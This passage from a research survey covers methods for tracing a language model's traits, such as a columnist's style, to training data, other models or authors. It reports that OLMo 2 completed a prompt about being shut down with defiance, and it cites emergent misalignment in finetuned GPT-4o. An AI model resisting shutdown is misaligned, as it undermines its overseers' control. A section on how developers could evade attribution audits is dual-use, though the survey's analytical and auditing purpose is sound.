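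Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to questions about a model's persona. When OLMo 2 completed the sentence "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with defiance, the document STRIDE ranked most influential was advice to contractors about a US government shutdown. When a small Qwen model claimed to have inner experiences, the top two examples were about a child travelling abroad and about illegal gun sales. The first result looks like a match on the word "shutdown", and the second has no obvious explanation. Without a retraining test, these results don't show where either answer came from.

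### Attribution through a model of the behaviour

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace how training examples change the features that go with a behaviour. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. First they chose 75 sparse autoencoder features whose average strength differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Then they fitted a regression that predicts refusal from those features:

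$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the strengths of the 75 features on one prompt. $Y$ holds the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", and $W$ gives each feature's weight in the prediction. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. Habibi and colleagues call $W$ a symbolic policy because people can read it as a list of labelled features that count for or against refusal.

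For each of 200 finetuning examples, Habibi and colleagues took one training step on that example alone, measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed across the prompts, and used these changes to calculate the change in $W$. They therefore measured how an update spreads to other prompts, a part of the influence calculation that the projection difference discards. With a plain gradient step of size $\eta$, the activations on another prompt change by approximately $-\eta K g$, where $K$ is the matrix that the projection difference replaces with the identity.

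The updates affected a wide range of features. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link between refusal and descriptions of religious or ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and questions about copyright permission. For some features, harmful and harmless examples changed the activations about equally, but harmful ones did more to raise the probability of refusal, a difference that a single influence score would not show.

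However, the regression is a crude approximation of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it reached 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also cannot capture any influence that works through features outside the chosen 75.

Habibi and colleagues then finetuned the model with and without the examples that seemed to act mainly on the wrong features. An LLM judge assessed 200 responses from each version, counting refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones as correct:

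| Version | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 85.0% |
| Finetuned on all 200 examples | 79.5% |
| Examples removed by an automatic rule | 80.0% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% |

The automatic rule improved one response out of 200, and human review improved nine. Even the better version was slightly less accurate than the model before finetuning, although it refused more of the harmful requests. The two removals left training sets of different sizes, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one random seed and did not test random removal for comparison. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen refusals might also have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests.

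The same approach could in principle break the columnist's style into parts. Researchers could fit a regression that predicts readers' ratings of resemblance from features for traits such as short openings and self-contradiction, then see which traits each training example strengthens. This would take a lot of compute, because every example needs its own training step and a new set of measurements. With 5,000 prompts, covering OLMo 2's preference pairs would take about 1.9 billion measurements. Researchers would probably have to rank the examples first with an activation score that takes less compute, then examine only those near the top.

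## Identifying the particular model, document or author behind a trait

Most methods for ranking training data work on groups. Xiao and Aranguri could remove 30,000 preference pairs without knowing whether any one pair mattered, as long as most were of the right kind. Naming the columnist as a source is harder because researchers have to rule out everything that would have had nearly the same effect, including reprints, colleagues who write like her and other models that imitate her. The true source may also be missing from the list of candidates.

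### Comparing models by their likely next words

The source of a trait can be another model, either because developers started from its weights or because they trained on its responses. Activations from two models are hard to compare directly, since the same number can stand for different things in each. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, get round this by translating activations into words:

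1. Each model reads 250 short prompts, mostly about facts or code, such as "The capital of Bhutan is".
2. The researchers take the activation at the last token, close to the final layer, and pass it through the model's output layer. This scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next one.
3. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as text.
4. For each prompt, they divide the number of entries that two models' lists share by the number that appear in either list. The average over all prompts is the overlap.

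If two lists of 20 share 10 entries, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured it for 32 open models whose relationships are mostly public:

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Finetuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 |
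| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

The models in the top row share no weights, yet they overlap more with each other than finetuned models do with their base models. A high overlap therefore doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both were trained on the same data. Three pairs is a small sample, but the same effect appeared in models that other organisations had trained on the same text collection, including one with a different kind of architecture.

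The researchers then tried to identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek had made by finetuning Qwen and Llama models to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Each had 33 candidates:

| Distilled model | Highest-ranked candidate | True base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) |
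| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) |

The ranking is good at finding the right model family but much less reliable at finding the exact base. The true base came first in one of the five cases and second in the other four. When the researchers removed it from the list, a close relative came first every time. The one success is fairly impressive, because a guess based on size and vocabulary would have picked the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B instead of the maths model.

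Compressed copies cause a similar problem. Storing a model's weights less precisely to save space also changes its lists slightly. An 8-bit copy of one model had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, while 4-bit copies of two models had overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82. The highest overlap between two different models was 0.81, for Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version. Overlap alone might therefore not distinguish a 4-bit copy from a finetuned relative, although it would easily distinguish either from a typical unrelated model.

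Identifying a model whose responses served as training data is even harder. Wu, Zhao and Chen treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, sampled its first token for each prompt, and counted how often other models' top choice matched it. The distilled Llama model matched 79% of the time and the original Llama-3.1-8B 69%, so distillation seems to have moved Llama towards the teacher. But Qwen3-8B, which is not one of the distilled models, matched 86% of the time, more than any distilled model tested. Someone without the original Llama for comparison might have picked the wrong model as the one trained on DeepSeek's responses.

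The models' final output was better evidence of family than their internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the final output separated related from unrelated pairs with a score of 0.90, or 0.87 with only the top five tokens, while overlap near the final layer scored 0.86. None of the prompts asked for a passage of prose, so the scores provide little evidence about whether two models share a style or persona.

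### Testing descent with training order

Two models can be trained on exactly the same data in different orders. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses training order to test whether one model descends from another. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of older writing survive. Language models similarly retain traces of all the texts they were trained on, but later texts leave slightly stronger ones.

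The test needs the original developer's training texts and the order in which they were used. It takes a sample of those texts, measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each, and computes the rank correlation between likelihood and position in training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random and the suspect model is unrelated to the original, any correlation is due to chance, even if both models were trained on the same texts.

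Four texts can be ordered in 24 ways. If the suspect model's likelihoods rose in exactly the training order, the p-value would be 1/24, or about 4%. This is the probability of a result at least as strong if the models were unrelated. Because the developer chose the order at random, the p-value is exact and doesn't depend on assumptions about the texts.

Real tests need many more texts, because the correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.01 with 10,000 texts and 0.001 with a million, so a weak correlation can be detected only in a large sample. Some texts are also easier to predict than others, and correcting for this with an unrelated model's likelihoods cut the amount of text needed about tenfold.

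Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 finetuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from small models that finetuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also indicated that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, was probably trained on the version of the dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

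A variant needs only text from the suspect model. The researchers retrain the last part of the original model several times with the data in a different order, then check whether the text is more likely under the original than under the retrained copies. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. The test lost its statistical power when the suspect model had been finetuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. Another version avoids retraining by counting phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens.

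The columnist could not run any of these tests herself, because few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. A positive result also would not identify a document or explain a trait, because it concerns the training run as a whole. It could still help her indirectly if an open model's published data included her articles. Proof that a commercial product descends from that model would then show that the product's weights had been exposed to her articles too.

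### Recognising the model behind a text

Activations can also help identify which model wrote a text. This would be useful for a dataset like OLMo 2's preference data if nobody had recorded which of the 20 models wrote each response. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) tests both a signal that occurs naturally in a model's writing and one that the researchers insert.

For the natural signal, four models wrote one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Each model then read its own summaries and the BBC's, and a linear classifier learned to distinguish them using the average activation at one layer. When the articles weren't shown, the classifier scored between 0.986 and 0.9999 on the 0.5-to-1 scale. The likelihood the model assigned to each summary distinguished them much less well, with scores of 0.52 or lower.

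This comparison doesn't justify the name "self-recognition". The classifier had to distinguish each model's own writing from human journalism, so it could have succeeded by detecting machine prose in general. To attribute a text to one model, it would also have to reject summaries by other models.

The inserted signal distinguishes individual sources. Ardoin and colleagues ran two copies of the same model and added a different random vector to the activations of each while it generated text. About 99.7% of each vector's entries were zero, leaving roughly 12 of 4,096 non-zero in Llama-3.1-8B. A small neural network then predicted the source at every token from the activations that the finished text produced in the model, and the majority prediction was taken as the answer.

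For Llama-3.1-8B, this method attributed texts with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 99.1 out of 100 on both answers to questions and news writing. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 85.3 and 83.8. Accuracy fell as the number of steered copies grew, but stayed well above chance. In a related test, the signal in news writing largely survived automatic paraphrasing.

These vectors are random, so they work as serial numbers and don't describe the model's style. Someone has to insert them before the text is written, so they can't be used to trace existing datasets or human authors. Both signals also identify only the source of a text. If a second model trains on a marked response, finding the mark shows which model wrote the response, but not whether the second model learned anything from it.

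### Whether a model trained on a document

To trace a trait to a single article, researchers usually begin by testing whether the article was in the model's training data, a problem called membership inference. In *Was My Data Used for Training?*, Tan, Luan and colleagues present NART, a method that uses activations to decide this.

NART cuts a text into pieces of 128 tokens and puts each one in a prompt that asks the model to continue or analyse it. It records the activation at the last token in every layer. Using labelled examples, it trains a neural network to group together texts that the model has seen and to place unseen texts further away. Each new piece gets the label of the nearest labelled example, and the whole text gets the label given to the majority of its pieces.

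This kind of test can easily mislead if the "seen" and "unseen" texts differ in other ways. Suppose the "seen" examples are the columnist's articles from 2019 and the "unseen" ones are from 2026. A classifier could accurately separate them by the prime ministers they mention, without learning anything about the model's training.

Tan and colleagues dealt with this by creating the exposure themselves. They collected Wikipedia pages, news stories and scientific papers published after the models' training data ended, then finetuned the models on a random part of each collection and used the rest as unseen texts. Simple classifiers that used only the texts' words or dates performed no better than chance. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, NART scored at least 0.965 on every collection with all seven models.

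Detecting pretraining data was harder. The table shows NART's results with its default features. The last column gives the share of seen texts it detected while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones.

| Model and data | Score | Seen texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three finetuned models, Wikipedia pages | 0.992 to 0.998 | 97% to 99% |
| Pythia-12B, pretraining data (the Pile) | 0.923 | 19% |
| DCLM-1B, pretraining data | 0.974 | 39% |

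Tan and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves weaker traces because it typically uses each text only once, whereas their finetuning used each one three or four times. They report the word-and-date checks only for their own three collections, so differences between the texts could still have improved the pretraining results.

As when monitoring responses, false alarms outnumber correct detections if few candidates are genuine. If a model had trained on 100 of 10,000 articles, NART would flag about 19 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, based on its rates for Pythia.

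NART also needs labelled examples similar to the text being tested. After training on Wikipedia pages and scientific papers, it scored only 0.71 on news stories with GPT-2 XL. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, its scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and collection. An outsider studying a model with undisclosed training data has no reliable labels. The columnist could use articles published after the model's release as unseen examples, but she'd have to guess which older articles the model was trained on, and the two sets would differ in date.

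Even a correct result may not single out one document. When GPT-4o reworded the texts, NART still distinguished rewrites of seen texts from rewrites of unseen ones, with scores of at least 0.95. This helps catch disguised copies, but it also means that a positive result for the columnist's article could come from training on another site's paraphrase of it.

### Which document supports an answer

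In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) start from a model's answer and search for the training document that supports it. To make sure they knew the right document, they used 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and other things. They trained nine open models on these articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked the models questions that the articles answered.

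The collection also contained decoys, which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but lack the facts needed to answer the questions. A search based on similarity should rank these decoys highly. Some questions were also harder because they used substituted words, a role-play scenario, irrelevant text or indirect phrasing.

Li and colleagues' activation method, SteerFuse, treats each document as a possible steering direction. It averages the activations that document $D$ produces to get a vector $v_D$, and asks whether adding this vector would make the model's answer more likely. Running the model again for every document would take too long, so it uses an approximation:

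$$\text{score}(D) = \cos\Big(\sum_i W_{y_i},\ v_D\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $W_{y_i}$ is that token's row in the output layer. Adding a small vector to the final activation raises the token's score in proportion to the dot product of that vector and the row. The token becomes more probable only if its score rises more than those of the other tokens, so an exact calculation would also subtract the probability-weighted average of all the rows. SteerFuse skips this subtraction to save time.

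The omission can cause ranking errors. Suppose the model gives equal probability to two invented place names, whose rows are (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average row is (2, 0), so the direction that favours the first name is (0, 1). A document vector of (1, 0) would raise both scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, but its cosine similarity with (2, 1) is 0.89, so SteerFuse would rank that document highly. Partly because of such errors, the method combines the activation score with an ordinary search for similar text.

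The table shows the percentage of questions for which a correct document, or a rewritten version of it, was among the top ten. The text search column shows the result of the best of eleven methods for each model and type of question. The trained ranker is a neural network that learned from answers with known sources, using activations, text features or both.

| Type of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
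|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Substituted words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse beat plain text search overall, but activations contributed little to the improvement. Li and colleagues attribute about 96% of the gain from combining the two scores to the text search, and the combination was on average only 2.0 points better than the stronger of its two parts. Activations helped most when the questions used substituted words, adding about 7.5 points, although SteerFuse still did worse on those questions than the best text search. The trained ranker showed a similar pattern, with activation features alone finding more than three times as many sources as text features alone when words were substituted.

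This suggests that activations are most useful when wording is a poor guide, which is encouraging for tracing style, since style can carry over to new subjects. But each of these questions had an answer in one article and its rewrites. The columnist argues against herself in hundreds of pieces, so a search for the document behind that habit has no single right answer. Li and colleagues also caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but doesn't establish that the document caused it.

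### Experiments on authors

None of these studies trained a model with and without one author's works and compared how strongly each version expressed the author's fingerprint. Chakrabarty and colleagues' finetuning experiment came closest, but it relied on readers' judgements.

Most of what such an experiment needs already exists. Li and colleagues trained nine models on a known set of articles and did all their work on a single high-end graphics processor. Tan and colleagues used texts that were too recent for the models to have seen before. For the columnist, researchers could combine the two:

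1. Choose an open model and collect articles that she published after its training data ended. Set some aside to build her fingerprint.
2. Train several copies of the model on the remaining articles. Train several others on the same amount of writing by another columnist who covers the same subjects.
3. Ask every copy for opinion pieces on new subjects, without naming either writer.
4. Run all the responses through the original model and compare their projections onto her fingerprint. Have readers judge the prose as well.

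This experiment would measure only the effect of adding her recent articles to a finished model. To find out what her older articles contributed, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining without them, which is feasible only for fairly small models.

Random selection, which gives Kuditipudi and colleagues their exact p-values, could provide more evidence from each training run. Researchers could collect articles by 20 columnists, choose 10 of the writers at random, train one model on their work and measure how far it moved along all 20 fingerprints. The probability that the 10 largest movements would belong to the 10 chosen writers by chance is 1 in 184,756, so that result would be strong evidence that training on columnists' articles generally moves a model towards their styles. The evidence about any one columnist would be much weaker, and a claim about her would still need repeated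 runs with and without her work.

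## How strongly a match supports a claim of influence

Most people who suspect a source can't train models to test their suspicion, so they usually rely on a match. Suppose a model writes an opinion piece about rents without being asked to imitate anyone, and the response projects strongly onto the columnist's fingerprint. How far this supports her claim of influence depends on how often a model that had never trained on her articles would produce an equally strong match.

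### Other explanations for a match

A prompt that requests the style is the alternative explanation that is easiest to overlook. Companies often put their own instructions before the conversation, where users can't see them, so the prompt may request a style even when the user didn't. Researchers who run the weights themselves control the whole prompt and can rule this out.

Imitators and writers in the same genre are harder to exclude. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found this problem in tests for exposure, which often flagged examples that resembled a model's training data but were not in it. In their example, an auditor presents such a test to a judge as proof that a company unlawfully used sensitive data, and the company can discredit the auditor by showing how often the test flags similar data it never used. Rezaei and Liu conclude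 that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which members of the group were in the training data. A fingerprint might likewise show that a model learned from chatty newspaper columns about housing without showing who wrote them.

Text about an author can also produce a match. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and was just as likely to pick "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would probably assign a higher probability to the first book with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has so much about Harry Potter. Someone who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the book. For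 a fair comparison, they would have to replace the name everywhere on the web, undo everything else the books had influenced, and retrain the model.

### A character the model already knew

If the match appears only after finetuning, the finetuning data may have brought out a persona that the model learned in pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog) sets out a theory of how this happens. To predict text well, a model has to learn what different writers and characters are like, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many of them. Later training refines one character, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response, and training on it makes the Assistant more like that character.

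The theory explains why models sometimes pick up traits that are not in the finetuning data. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is probably writing in the nineteenth century, and the model seems to have adopted other traits of a writer from that period. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although no training example showed it doing so.

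Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work well after it, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. When researchers finetuned GPT-4o into emergent misalignment, the feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

Something similar could happen with the columnist. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on replies written by people who have never read her, and the replies open briefly and concede a point near the end. If the model learned her style in pretraining, those replies might make it write more like her in other ways too. Comparing checkpoints would show her style growing stronger during finetuning, and a ranking of the finetuning data would pick out the replies. Both results would be correct, but the style would have come from pretraining.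 A retraining test that started after pretraining could show only that the replies made the model use the style more.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly evidence that favours the theory. They call this possible bias a streetlight effect. Some features, such as ones for refusal, do appear only after post-training, though these were under 1% of the total in one study Marks and colleagues cite.

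Marks and colleagues also report a result that would not be expected if the model were merely playing the Assistant. A user's message said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers (a probability problem) and one that it strongly dislikes (planning a mass poisoning). When Claude completed the user's message, it gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each outcome about 50%, so post-training had evidently changed predictions outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less accurate as developers do more post-training, though they had not noticed this during 2025. Their evidence mostly concerns traits and behaviour, so applying the theory to one columnist's prose is speculative.

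### An invented example

The following example uses invented figures to calculate the effect of these rival explanations. Suppose a fingerprint test reports a match for 90% of models trained on an author's work and for 15% of other models. Before running the test, the columnist thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model was trained on her articles.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models in the same position, 270 of the 300 trained on her articles match, as do 105 of the other 700. A match therefore raises the probability that a model was trained on her articles from 30% to 270/375, or 72%.

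Now suppose she has many imitators, whose work raises the rate of matches among the other models from 15% to 60%. This gives 420 false matches instead of 105, so the probability that a matching model was influenced by her falls to 270/690, or 39%. The test detects her influence as often as before, but a match is now only weak evidence of it.

The general rule is easiest to see with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{trained} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not trained} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{trained})}{P(\text{not trained})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{trained})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not trained})}$$

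The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. It is 90/15 = 6 without the imitators and 90/60 = 1.5 with them.

Searching through many authors weakens a match further. If exactly one of 100 candidates is a true source, it has a 90% chance of matching, but about 15 of the other 99 will match too. When all 100 are equally likely beforehand, a matching author has a 0.9/(0.9 + 14.85), or 6%, chance of being the true source. A stricter threshold that catches only 45% of true sources but falsely matches 0.1% of other authors raises that chance to 82%. This is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that researchers should judge exposure tests by how many true cases they find at very low false positive rates. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

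A match on a second test with the same rates would raise the columnist's 72% to 94%, but only if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. Two tests that use the same fingerprint will probably produce false matches because of the same imitators, and if the tests always agree, the second adds no evidence.

Even 72% is only a probability of exposure, and the probability of influence could be much lower.

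### Why the false match rate is hard to measure

To measure the 15% for a real model, researchers would have to train many versions of it without the columnist's articles and count how many still matched. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this is impossible for large commercial models, because outsiders don't know what else is in the training data and couldn't afford the training runs if they did. So they think tests that infer exposure from a model's behaviour can't reliably prove it. Their paper is about exposure tests, but a fingerprint match faces the same problem.

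The usual substitute is to test the one available model on other texts that it can't have seen. This measures how often that model matches other texts, but the columnist needs to know how often models trained without her text would match it. Zhang, Das and colleagues show how much these two rates can differ. Suppose half of all models trained without the target text would do unusually well on it by chance, but none would do so on the comparison texts. The estimated false match rate would be zero, when the true rate is 50%.

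The comparison texts also have to resemble the target. For example, researchers can compare a newspaper's articles from just before the model's training data ended with its articles from just after. But if the developer collected the newspaper's articles a year earlier, the training data contains neither group.

A match is some evidence of influence, but anyone who estimates the strength of that evidence for a commercial model is relying on a false match rate that they can't check directly.

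### What an outsider can establish

Someone without a commercial model's weights or training data can still show that the model expresses a style by collecting its responses to prompts that don't request that style. They could also run those responses through an open model and compute projections from its activations. This measures the style of the text in the open model's activation space but does not reveal the commercial model's activations.

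For exposure, Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend three methods that avoid estimating a false match rate from other texts:

1. Canaries. The author hides a random string in the code of a web page and later checks how predictable the model finds it compared with the other strings she could have drawn. If there were 1,000 possible strings and hers is among the 10 most predictable, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1%.
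2. Watermarks. Software shifts a text's wording slightly towards a secret, randomly chosen list of words, and a model trained on the text picks up some of that preference. Researchers can detect this even when only 5% of the training text has the watermark.
3. Extraction. A short prompt gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, perhaps two or three sentences, that the prompt did not contain.

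The first two have to be in place before training. Canaries also require the probabilities the model assigns to text, which a commercial service may not provide. One columnist's share of a pretraining collection is far less than 5%, so a watermark would be more useful for detecting finetuning on her work.

None of these methods measures influence on style. A canary, for example, has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it and it can't affect other pages.

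### When removing a source changes nothing

A retraining test measures influence directly, but in a large dataset it may find no influence from any single source. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes experiments by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on diffusion models, which generate images. They built each model from many components trained on different parts of the data. They then tested what a model would have produced without a certain training image by switching off every component trained on that image and generating the output again. For these models, this gives an exact answer without retraining.

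The more images a model had trained on, the less its output changed after removing any one image or group of images, an effect Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. According to Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, the largest collection had 162,770 images, and in some tests the researchers removed all of an artist's works at once. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing everything by Robert Campin substantially changed an image that resembled a painting attributed to him or to Rogier van der Weyden. In a model trained on 50,000, removing everything by Thomas Jones barely changed an image that resembled one of his works.

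They also measured how often the training image that most resembled an output was not the one that had affected it. This rate rose towards 100% as the training sets grew. Kaptur concludes that creators should stop basing their cases on resemblance.

Dai argues that if removing each item in turn changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This holds if a source is responsible only when the output depended on it alone. But suppose a model needs to train on only the columnist or one of her two imitators to write in her style. Removing any one of the three would then change nothing, even though the style depends on having at least one of them. Diario TI's *Los modelos de difusión pierden trazabilidad individual al ampliar sus datos de entrenamiento* points out that the outputs still depend on the training data as a whole. Dai and Gifford themselves suggest that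 decay happens because large collections contain the same features many times.

Their result may not apply to the columnist. They measured changes in single images, whereas her influence might be a small shift visible only when averaged over many responses. Large image generators also still produce occasional near-copies of training images, and those can be traced. MIT says it is an open question whether attribution decays the same way in large language models.

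### Ranking the evidence

Resemblance is the weakest evidence for a claim of influence, and a successful retraining test is by far the strongest. Comparisons between checkpoints and rankings of training data are in between, and mainly help researchers decide which data to remove and which to retrain on.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can support | Most useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The model writes in a style like hers | Matched authors, placebo directions |
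| Change across checkpoints | The style grew stronger during one stage | The same stage with another author's text, several seeds |
| Data ranking | Certain examples push towards the change | Placebo directions, matched authors among the candidates |
| Retraining test | Her articles made a difference | Removing a matched author's articles instead, several seeds |

Matched authors share her subjects and period, like the ten colleagues in the earlier example. Researchers build placebo directions the same way as the fingerprint, but from texts that should yield no fingerprint, such as two random halves of a mixed pile of columns. These directions show how large a projection the procedure produces by itself. With 19 placebo directions from suitable texts, the real fingerprint would have the largest of the 20 projections by chance 1 time in 20.

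A change between checkpoints from before and after a training stage is better evidence of influence than a resemblance to the training data, because it rules out anything the model already did before that stage. But the stage may only have brought out a style the model had learned earlier.

Data ranking can easily become circular. If researchers rank the training data against a fingerprint built from her articles, those articles should come near the top whether or not they affected the model. A better test ranks the data against the change in the model's responses, as Xiao and Aranguri did, and includes work by matched authors among the candidates. Even then, the true source may not resemble the trait at all, as with the model that learned to like cats from sequences of numbers.

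The result of a retraining test is easier to judge when researchers train several models with different random seeds. Suppose they train five models with her articles and five without, and each of the five trained with them scores higher for resemblance than all five trained without. If the articles had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. That is much better evidence than a large gap between a single pair of models. A negative result is harder to interpret, because imitations and reprints still in the training data may have taught the model the same style.

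For all four kinds of evidence, researchers should choose the layer, prompts, fingerprint and threshold before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep changing the test until they find a match. With a false match rate of 15%, someone who tries ten independent settings has an 80% chance of at least one false match.

### How a developer could hide a match

A developer can use the same flexibility to avoid a match. If a test detects a true source 90% of the time and the developer tries it with 20 independent settings, there is an 88% chance that at least one will miss the source. Settings tried on a single model would not be independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a developer can mislead by publishing only the most convenient result. An outside auditor could prevent this by fixing the test in advance and publishing every result.

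Developers could also remove the fingerprint by penalizing activations that project onto the columnist's direction during finetuning. Galeone and colleagues showed that a direction that detects a behaviour may not control it, so the projection could fall while the prose stayed much the same. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data might also hide the evidence, as it did for some of Minder and colleagues' false-fact models.

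An even simpler trick is to reorder the numbers in the activations and change the weights to match. The model would write exactly as before, but a fingerprint built on the earlier version would no longer work. An auditor can counter this by rebuilding the fingerprint on the model under test, and can counter a penalty by building new fingerprints from articles the developer hasn't seen. Readers should also judge the prose, since a low projection proves little if they still recognise her style.

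Filtering the outputs requires no change to the model. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford describe generating images repeatedly and keeping only those that no single source affects by more than a set amount. Gifford says the industry is obliged to do this because it lets companies show that their images don't derive from any one person's work. Kaptur is sceptical of counting untraceable output as compliance. The selected images may be untraceable, but they would misrepresent what the model usually produces.

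### Influence and legal copying

Influence and copyright infringement are separate questions. Musicologize, a music commentary site, argues that a creator is liable only for protectable expression from an earlier work that appears in the new one, and that influence is irrelevant. On that view, a model that learned the columnist's habit of arguing against herself might be heavily influenced by her without infringing her copyright. A model whose usual style shows no influence from her could still infringe by reproducing two paragraphs of one article word for word.

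Whether a company copied work during training doesn't depend on what its model later writes. The company might be liable for how it trained the model even if it could argue that an output can't be attributed to anyone (The Art Newspaper, 2026). Attribution evidence could still matter in a dispute over an output. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford see unattributability as a way to refute access, the element of infringement that requires the alleged copier to have had the original to copy from. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, says that reliable attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He expects attribution to fail for the most interesting models, so courts will need other methods. A European Parliament briefing (2025) similarly describes the link between an output and the data that influenced it as not directly traceable.

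Lawmakers could also give creators credit without making infringement easier to prove. Geddes (2026) proposes that the US Congress strengthen attribution rights, for example by requiring an output's metadata to disclose copyrighted training data. This would direct consumers to the original creators of a popular style. Developers with good records could list their training data, but to name the creators behind a particular output, they would need a reliable way to measure influence.

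Music licensing has begun to use estimates of influence. STIM, a Swedish organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, licenses music for training AI models. It divides the payment for training equally among all the licensed works, but it intends to pay for generated music according to which works influenced the output. Licensees must use an attribution provider, such as Sureel, and initially submit monthly analyses so that STIM can evaluate the technology. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and where it isn't reliable, payments will depend on how the service used the works in training. The first licensee was Songfox, a music-generation startup, according to *Sweden’s STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*.

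STIM's description of the licence doesn't mention activations. Sureel mentions them on an undated page about image generators, which describes two products. One needs the training images, the prompt and the finished image. The other also needs the full training history and "every activation of every layer" while the model generates an image. The page doesn't connect this second product with STIM's licence. It also describes the system as "carefully tuned to best match human perception", which calls for caution because an image can look like an artist's work without depending on it.

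Sureel also has a patent, *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024), which describes measuring each creator's influence while the model trains. This would avoid having to reconstruct influence from the finished model. The results are stored in a "static attribution vector", which helps to determine payments. The vector is a record of estimated influence, not a direction in activation space.

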